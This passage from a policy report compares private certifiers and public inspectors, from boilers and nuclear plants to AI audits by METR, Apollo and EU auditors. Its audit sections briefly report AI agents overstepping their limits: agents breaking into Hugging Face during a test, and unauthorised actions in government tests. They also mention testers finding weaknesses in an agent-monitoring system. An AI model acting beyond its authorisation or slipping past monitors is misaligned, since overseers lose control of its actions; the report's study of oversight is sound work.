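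Courts acted faster against the food producers than in the Grenfell and Brumadinho cases. Peanut Corporation's president was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015, and the two brothers who owned Jensen Farms pleaded guilty and received probation.

### Causes that recur

Five weaknesses appear in more than one of these cases, and for each, a fairly ordinary check might have exposed the danger.

| Weakness | Clear example | Check that might have exposed the danger |
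|---|---|---|
| The audit covered too little | Jensen Farms' auditor took no samples for listeria | Swabbing the equipment and the melons |
| The certifier relied on the client's documents | The BBA didn't see the bad test of Arconic's cassettes | Commissioning its own test of each version |
| The client knew when inspectors were coming | PIP hid its industrial silicone | An unannounced visit |
| The certifier wanted more work from the client | TÜV SÜD signed despite a low safety margin | A second opinion from engineers Vale hadn't chosen |
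| Public officials relied on the approval | Brazil's mining agency classed the dam as low-risk | Government inspections of a sample of certified dams |

Fixing any one weakness wouldn't have prevented every failure. A surprise visit would probably have caught PIP, but neither that nor better access would have helped at Brumadinho, where the engineers already had the figures. An auditor with every document it needs can still fail if it is afraid to report what it finds.

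Somebody inside the company usually knew about the danger before the disaster, as with Boeing's test, PIP's silicone, Arconic's certificates and Peanut Corporation's salmonella. Letting auditors interview staff in private and legally protecting employees who speak up might therefore be more useful than a longer checklist. At an AI developer, such interviews could reveal a test result that managers left out of the safety report.

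AI audits could easily have some of the same weaknesses. The Illinois audit is narrow, since it mainly checks whether a developer followed its own plan. A developer that knows the inspection date could pause a risky internal use of its models for a week. An auditor who reads about safety tests but never runs any may, like the BBA, not learn about a test that went badly.

The weakness in the table's last row is harder to fix, because public agencies use private certifiers partly to save work. The agencies still need enough inspectors to check a random sample and respond to complaints, such as surgeons' reports of ruptured implants. They also need auditors to send warnings directly to them, which would have helped at Brumadinho. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to do this.

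### What disasters can't prove

People who study only disasters miss certifiers' successes, because nobody holds an inquiry when an honest certifier makes a factory replace a dangerous machine and no accident happens. U.S. airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one passenger, and the FAA delegated much of its approval work to manufacturers throughout that time. The 737 MAX was still dangerous, but this record shows why one terrible case isn't enough to judge whether delegation usually works.

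A feature shared by all five cases may also have nothing to do with causing them. Suppose inspectors gave advance notice in all five, and that 95% of all inspections come with notice. If notice made no difference to safety, the chance of finding it in five unrelated disasters would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If only half of all inspections came with notice, the chance would be about 3%, and the pattern would be good evidence that notice is dangerous. Inquiries don't usually collect the figures on ordinary inspections needed to tell which is true.

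Clients pay for most private certification, so most of its failures will involve client payment, whether or not that payment does any harm. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid, because it had a comparison group and included plants where nothing dramatic happened.

Hindsight makes certifiers look more careless than they were. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods. Only 24% of those judging in advance thought it should, but 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to. Investigators face the same bias. The low safety margin at Brumadinho now looks like an obvious reason to refuse a certificate, but to judge whether it was one at the time, they would need to know how many dams with similar margins are still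 standing.

Disasters still provide evidence that is missing from the statistics. The PIP case shows that a manufacturer can deceive a certifier for years by preparing for announced visits, even if this rarely happens. Brumadinho shows that a respected certifier can approve a dam despite doubts among its own engineers. A single case is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard such as accreditation or a famous auditor's reputation always works. It can't show that public inspectors would have done better, and in these cases the public authorities had mostly failed too.

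## Where private certification has worked, and how it compares with public inspection

American steam boilers became far safer in the century after insurers began inspecting them. Supporters of private oversight also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the industry body that rates American nuclear plants. All three probably helped, but laws, liability and technology changed over the same decades, so private inspection can't explain all of the improvement.

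### Steam boilers

In the 1850s American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer that opened in Connecticut in 1866. The company sold insurance and inspection together. It had to pay if a boiler it insured exploded, so it had a reason to find faults that an owner might ignore. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers during one February in its early years. According to the company's own *The history of HSB*, its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

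Boilers kept exploding after insurers began inspecting them. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) gives Hartford's figures for 1880: 170 explosions, 259 people killed and 555 injured. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, reports 198 explosions in 1887 and a ten-year average of about the same number. Two decades of insurers' inspections hadn't reduced the total, but steam power in American factories roughly doubled during the 1880s, so the risk per boiler probably fell. The totals also include boilers that no insurer had inspected, so a comparison of insured and uninsured boilers would be much better evidence.

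On 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people and injured 117. A Hartford manager blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The crack was hidden where two plates overlapped. If the manager was right, a more careful inspection wouldn't have prevented the explosion, but a rule against that kind of joint would have.

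Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules and passed a boiler law in 1907, although manufacturers complained of "needless government interference". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, then wrote a national code and published it in 1915. Most American states and Canadian provinces later made the code law (ASME, *140 Years and Counting*). Under Wisconsin's version, an inspector may work for a state, a city or an insurer, but must have passed a written examination under the rules of a state or province that uses the code (Wisconsin Legislature).

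The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which represents the public officials in charge of boiler safety, counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure equipment in the ten years to 2001, less than half the number killed in 1880 alone. The Board also argues that inspections prevent accidents, on the grounds that inspectors find far more violations than there are accidents. This is weak evidence, since most violations might never have caused an accident.

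Insurers supplied most of the early inspectors and learned why boilers failed. ASME's engineers turned this kind of knowledge into a design code, and the law applied it to owners who would never have bought insurance. Stronger steel, welding and automatic controls also made boilers safer, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. Nobody can say precisely how much each of these contributed, but the timing suggests that voluntary inspection alone wasn't enough.

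### Underwriters Laboratories and its competitors

The fire insurers who first backed UL also supported a national electrical code, which many cities and states adopted as law. UL tests a sample before issuing its label. Its inspectors then visit factories unannounced, typically four times a year, to check that the products on sale match the sample, whereas PIP's certifier never made an unannounced visit.

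OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, once named only UL and one other laboratory in its rules. After a smaller laboratory sued, OSHA opened the market in 1988 to any laboratory that met its conditions. A laboratory must be independent of the equipment's manufacturers and of the employers that use it, and OSHA recognises it only for particular test standards. OSHA can penalise employers that use uncertified electrical equipment, and it can withdraw a laboratory's recognition.

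Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so a lenient laboratory could still attract customers. But it has less room for leniency than an AI auditor would, because a product standard specifies what to measure and what result counts as a pass. If a heater's surface must stay below a certain temperature, a second laboratory can check the result by buying the same model and measuring it.

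Hoverboards show how quickly private standards can develop and why they may still need public backing. The self-balancing scooters became popular in 2015, and many had batteries that caught fire. Between December 2015 and mid-February 2016, the Consumer Product Safety Commission learned of 52 fires in 24 states. UL had a safety standard ready by February. The commission then pushed companies to follow it, warning manufacturers and importers that it would treat hoverboards that didn't meet the standard as defective. That July, companies recalled about half a million hoverboards.

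Circuit breakers, grounded sockets and lawsuits against manufacturers also made electrical products safer. Comparing certified products with uncertified ones wouldn't isolate UL's contribution, because a manufacturer that avoids testing probably skimps on safety in other ways too.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to police itself and submit to stricter public regulation. Two months later, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is a nonprofit, but the heads of the companies it inspects control its board and fund its budget, which appears to be a clear conflict of interest.

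The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 permanent inspectors and engineers on loan from other companies spent two weeks at the plant, watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

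Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. Any chief executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The chief executives had good reason to care about one another's grades. Under federal law, each owner buys $500 million of liability insurance per site, and a shared pool brings the total available to more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owners pay into that pool after a serious accident at any of their plants. They also own a mutual insurer, NEIL, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL can demand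 up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs more money.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) charges lower premiums for sites with top grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its insurance. INPO can also suspend a member, although INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that it had never needed to.

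INPO's best-known success also depended on the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, but the reactors stopped only when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

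American nuclear plants improved greatly over this period. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

Tougher NRC rules and years of operating experience must have contributed to these gains. Plant owners also had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor stops for a day and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner loses $960,000 of sales. Many safety improvements therefore also raised profits, which isn't true of, say, delaying an AI model for another month of tests. INPO also judged its own results, and no group of American plants operated outside INPO for comparison.

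Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that INPO does better than the regulator, the NRC, because INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators who know where to look, while the NRC's concentrate on paperwork. INPO can match industry salaries, which helps it recruit these operators. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned INPO's impartiality because the industry funds it.

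Public and private oversight both failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, according to the Government Accountability Office. A review described in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concluded that the NRC, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on earlier warning signs at other plants. Spreading such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs. INPO started special reviews of this kind of corrosion in 2003, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

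INPO keeps its grades secret from the public. Secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but residents near a plant can't learn that it received a 4. If a plant's owner hasn't reported a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. This duty and the NRC's own inspections make the secrecy easier to defend. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that industry self-policing "is not a substitute for government".

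### Private and public inspection of hospitals

None of these histories offers a direct comparison between similar sites under private and public inspection. American hospitals offer a closer one. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a hospital can either pay a government-approved private accreditor or have a state agency inspect it. About three-quarters choose a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission.

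*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used records of more than 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics.

| Outcome | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
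|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that accreditation isn't associated with lower mortality. The difference in mortality for medical patients would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but they used a stricter one because they were testing four outcomes. If the difference is real, it is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, which is worth having.

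But the difference may have nothing to do with the inspectors. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about 36% of the accredited ones. Richer hospitals may also be more likely to pay for accreditation. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and location but couldn't measure every difference between the hospitals, and they expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either kind of inspector protects patients better. It also can't show how hospitals would perform without any inspection.

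Supporters of accreditation cite a larger body of research. Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues in a surgeons' magazine, counted 170 studies with statistical analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and none reported overall harm. But many such studies compare accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones, or hospitals that meet an accreditor's standards well with hospitals that meet them badly. They may show that accreditation is useful, but they don't show that private accreditors do better than public inspectors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) doesn't settle the matter either, because it compared two private accreditors with each other.

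In 2004, GAO reported on 500 hospitals that state inspectors had re-examined after the Joint Commission accredited them. The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157, and the Joint Commission had failed to identify such deficiencies at 123 of those. The Joint Commission has since switched to unannounced visits, so it may do better now. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Lam and colleagues, since a hospital can break an important rule without more of its patients dying.

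In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around the Joint Commission's surprise visits. Patients admitted during the week of a visit were less likely to die, but the death rate then returned to its previous level. Hospital staff seem to take more care while inspectors are watching. An AI developer's staff might do the same during an audit, which is a reason for auditors to examine records from ordinary weeks too.

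### Medical devices in Europe and America

Private certifiers approve medical devices in Europe, while the FDA does so in the United States. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, there had been safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

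This evidence against private certifiers is weaker than it looks because the two systems also had different rules. In Europe a device had to be reasonably safe and work as intended, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical tests, according to NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. American law generally required trials showing that high-risk devices were safe and effective. A public agency applying Europe's rules might have approved many of the same devices.

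The Europe-first group also includes 103 devices that America had not approved at all. Some of their manufacturers may not have applied to the FDA because they expected to be rejected. Others may have released early versions in Europe and fixed the faults before applying to the FDA, so that European patients in effect tested the devices for Americans.

Strict public review can delay access to useful devices. For devices that went through the FDA's most demanding process, American approval came a median of three years after European approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Some patients presumably suffered or died while waiting for a device that worked. The FDA's review isn't always demanding, though. About 40% of the devices approved in both places used a quicker route, which *From Registry to Reality* (2025) criticises because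 a manufacturer need only show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Later work has repeated the finding of Hwang and colleagues without separating the effect of the certifiers from that of the rules. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) quotes an email in which a European certifier described itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive. *Priorities for medical device regulatory approval*, by European cardiologists, suggests considering a single public regulator.

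The FDA has also tried private reviewers, in a programme that began as a pilot in 1996. Manufacturers of some low- and moderate-risk devices can pay an accredited firm to review an application, but the FDA makes the final decision. For years its staff often repeated the private reviewers' work, which removed much of the saving, and in 2017 the agency agreed to stop doing so routinely. A simple comparison of recall rates would favour the private reviewers, because the programme excludes the highest-risk devices. The FDA could make a fair comparison by randomly assigning eligible applications to private or public reviewers.

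### What the successes have in common

The three industries share some conditions that made private inspectors more useful, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Boilers | Electrical products | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are frequent enough to measure | Explosions | Fires and shocks | Emergency shutdowns and smaller faults | Yes for ordinary faults, no for catastrophes |
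| A payer bears losses | Insurers | Fire insurers, at first | Plant owners, through shared insurance | Rarely |
| A public body can step in | States | OSHA, CPSC and local officials | NRC | State fines; only improvised federal powers to stop a release |
| Inspectors apply an agreed standard | ASME code | Written test standards | INPO's performance objectives | Not yet |

**Measurable failures.** AI models make ordinary mistakes often enough for inspectors to count them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 tests. INPO's work with nuclear plants shows that an inspector can learn from minor events without waiting for a disaster. But engineers understand fairly well how a failed pump or a tired operator could lead to a meltdown. Researchers know much less about which small AI failures are warning signs of a large one, and a model that rarely misbehaves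 in tests could still help someone make a biological weapon.

The evidence for having certifiers paid by those who bear the losses is less clear than the table suggests, because manufacturers now pay UL and hospitals pay their own accreditors. Standard tests and public oversight may partly make up for a payer who doesn't bear the losses. Frontier AI currently lacks both, so the payer's incentives matter more. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit. A shared insurance pool like the nuclear industry's could also lead developers to monitor one another.

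Such a pool wouldn't be enough to create an INPO for AI. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an engineer on loan from another company seldom worked for a competitor. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would see secrets very valuable to OpenAI. The Oil Spill Commission raised similar doubts about an INPO for drilling companies, whose technology varies more than that of nuclear plants and who worry about revealing it to competitors. AI inspectors could come from universities or specialist firms instead, though they would know less about how a frontier developer works from day to day.

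**Public power in reserve** is the easiest condition to create, because a legislature can create it by passing a law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The NRC's power is broader, because it can shut down a badly run plant without showing that an accident is imminent.

Agreed standards will probably take longer. Almost half a century passed between the founding of Hartford Steam Boiler and ASME's code, and boilers changed much more slowly than AI models do. The hospital study suggests that private inspectors might do about as well as public ones where a fixed test already exists, such as checking whether a developer stored its model weights on properly protected servers. Judging whether a new model is safe enough to release is more like approving a new heart device, where the evidence the law requires may matter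 more than who reviews it.

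## What AI audits have shown so far

Private inspectors tend to do better when they have a fixed test to apply. New York City's Local Law 144 gave auditors of hiring software a test that involves little more than arithmetic. But few employers have published a result, and the city has rarely checked whether the others were required to publish one.

### New York City's hiring audits

The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

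The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate of 40% divided by the men's 50%, or 0.8. Federal employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under other laws.

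About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

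Employers also have a reason not to publish their results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant's lawyers, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a fine that the city seldom imposes. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits. They had to search one website at a time because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The audits also had serious gaps, because many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the missing answers can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 170 of 400 women, so that the women's rate is 0.85 times the men's. Another 200 applicants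 didn't state their sex. If the tool advanced 60 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women in that group, the true ratio is 0.73.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. An auditor can follow the city's rules exactly and still miss a disparity among the top scorers. For example, if an employer interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants, men and women could score above the median at the same rate while the employer interviews 40 men and 10 women.

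### A regulator that seldom looked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found hardly any problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, some involving auditors' independence and methods. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

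The department mostly waited for complaints, which were very rare. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, most of the calls didn't reach the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no such power.

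The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain, to look for violations proactively, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would have had to look for violations to find such evidence.

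### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves companies much less room to opt out. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows the act, including the duty to limit risks such as illegal content and harm to children.

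Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor may still sell the company unrelated services, such as tax advice. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The company can remove confidential details from the public report, but EU officials receive the full one. Illinois's audit provisions entitle officials only to a redacted copy.

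KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all of the first audits, and many of the platforms were already their clients, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Two smaller firms did one audit each, FTI Consulting of X and Holistic AI of Wikipedia.

These auditors were willing to criticise the companies paying them. KPMG employees report in Compact's *From regulation to reality* that 18 of 19 platforms received adverse or qualified opinions in the first round, published in late 2024. A qualified opinion means the company complied except for particular failures, and an adverse opinion is harsher. Only two of the 19, X and AliExpress, had changed auditor by the second round, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). At least 16 platforms therefore kept an auditor that had criticised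 them.

This is the best evidence so far that auditors paid by a technology company can report its problems. The auditors had legal rights of access, public officials would read their full reports, and large firms had a reputation to protect. But an auditor risks little by criticizing a platform when nearly every other auditor is critical too, because the platform can't easily find a more lenient one. An auditor may also find it easier to report a missing document than to tell a client that its product harms children. X changed auditors after receiving one of the more critical reports. That looks like auditor shopping, though companies also change auditors for other reasons.

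The audits' content is less impressive. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks themselves. The DSA requires platforms, for example, to handle reports of illegal content in a timely manner. If a platform defines "timely" as within ten days and meets that target, an auditor who accepts the definition will find no fault. The Illinois audit has the same weakness, since developers write the safety plans that auditors check.

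Much of the work also consisted of reviewing companies' internal processes. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, argues for auditing the algorithms as well. For instance, an auditor could open test accounts with the profile of a 13-year-old and record what the platform recommends. Zornetta (2026) examined reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the companies' claims about transparency. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), also of KPMG, report problems with transparency in the second round, which covered 23 services.

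The Commission hasn't relied on the audits to start its cases. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened in December 2023, before any of these audits came out. The act will soon require OpenAI to have ChatGPT audited every year, because the Commission listed it as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

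### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires only some high-risk AI systems to be checked by notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. Products that already need a notified body's approval, including many medical devices, will also need it for their AI. So will some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Makers of most other high-risk systems will assess their own, including makers of hiring software, for which New York requires an outside auditor.

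Under the act's original timetable, these rules were to apply to hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even on the original timetable, certifiers would have had only a few months of experience by now, so there is no track record yet.

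The Commission's AI Office, a public body, supervises the developers of frontier models, which don't go through notified bodies. The office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, already gives the office technical help under a contract. Because government hires these private experts, they don't depend on the developer for their fee.

### Assessments that developers arrange

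No American law yet requires frontier developers to admit auditors, so the deepest assessments have depended on developers' consent. METR has published the most detail about the terms of its assessments. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing access from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models with public weights, which anyone can test without permission.

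METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers, and it also answered a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) says it changed no conclusions because of this requirement. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

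METR investigated more deeply in a trial between February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and some private information about how the companies used them (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from omissions it points out. Every redacted audit should include such a statement, because without one readers can't tell whether a company has removed a trade secret or a bad result.

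Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive people, has accepted similar invitations. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Many companies would have preferred to keep such advice private. But Anthropic decided both whether to follow the advice and whether to publish it.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

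Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work. METR's draft reports pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data. The team spent six days there in total, read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts and questioned nine researchers. METR says it significantly revised its report after each return visit. If OpenAI had given no further access after the first visit, METR would have had to publish a weaker report or none at all.

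METR couldn't test the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. METR had to request data from OpenAI because it couldn't search the company's systems itself, and OpenAI set the dates it could examine. The agreed scope excluded four things a regulator would probably want to know first: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate.

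METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is direct evidence that an assessor can feel pressure to please a developer that isn't paying it.

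| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's August investigation | Yearly DSA audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the company take part? | It chose to | It chose to | The law requires it |
| What could the assessor see? | The model, its reasoning and written answers | Data that OpenAI supplied, and staff | Relevant data and premises |
| Who paid? | METR's donors; OpenAI gave access | METR's donors; OpenAI gave about $400,000 of access | The platform |
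| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI had to approve the report | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The platform can redact the public version, but officials get the full one |

Voluntary access has improved since. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses. Anthropic had allowed a similar test in March. These tests produced useful public evidence, but a company with something to hide could have refused them.

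### Certificates for AI agents

Businesses that buy AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can already look for a private certificate. AIUC, the AI insurance company that Dattani co-founded, created a standard called AIUC-1 that covers areas such as security, reliability and data handling. In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a company's controls over areas such as data security. Testers try out the agents directly and repeat the tests every quarter.

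The quarterly tests are a clear improvement on a yearly review of documents. The certificate also suits its market, because a business that buys an unreliable agent suffers much of the damage itself and so has a reason to prefer a strict certifier. The public learns much less from the certificate about whether the underlying model could help a terrorist.

Everyone involved has a commercial interest. AIUC sets the standard and also sells insurance, and the AICPA's members sell SOC 2 examinations. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and argues that the White House accord should have specified who is qualified to assess developers. The argument is sound, but strict qualifications would also protect established firms from new competitors. Selling insurance may lead AIUC to keep its standard rigorous, because it could have to pay claims after a lax certification, but the same incentive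 didn't make most cyber insurers thorough.

### Are there enough auditors?

The summary of Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, exaggerates the shortage of auditors for the compliance audits that Illinois has ordered when it describes them as "a profession that does not exist". If a moderately thorough audit takes eight people four months, auditing six developers every year would take 192 months of work a year, or 16 full-time auditors. A few hundred people already work at specialised AI assessment bodies. Accounting firms could supply many of the staff, because they are used to checking whether a company followed its own procedures.

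The shortage of people who can judge whether safeguards are adequate is worse. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, and many of them do research instead of assessments. METR also takes no money for its assessments, so to become a developer's yearly auditor it would have to change that policy or work unpaid. Desai notes that an audit team would need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. It would also need specialists in fields such as biology.

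People who can detect a model's hidden dangerous abilities can usually also help build models, and developers can pay them in shares. Funding can help auditors compete for these people. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to pay 100 people $350,000 a year for two years.

Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If dozens of small firms held developers' secrets, some would probably be easier to hack than the developers.

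A shortage of qualified evaluators can give developers an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, published in 2025, generally expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but lets a developer go without if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A developer that would rather avoid outsiders has little reason to search hard. A public list of qualified evaluators would make it harder for developers to claim they couldn't find one.

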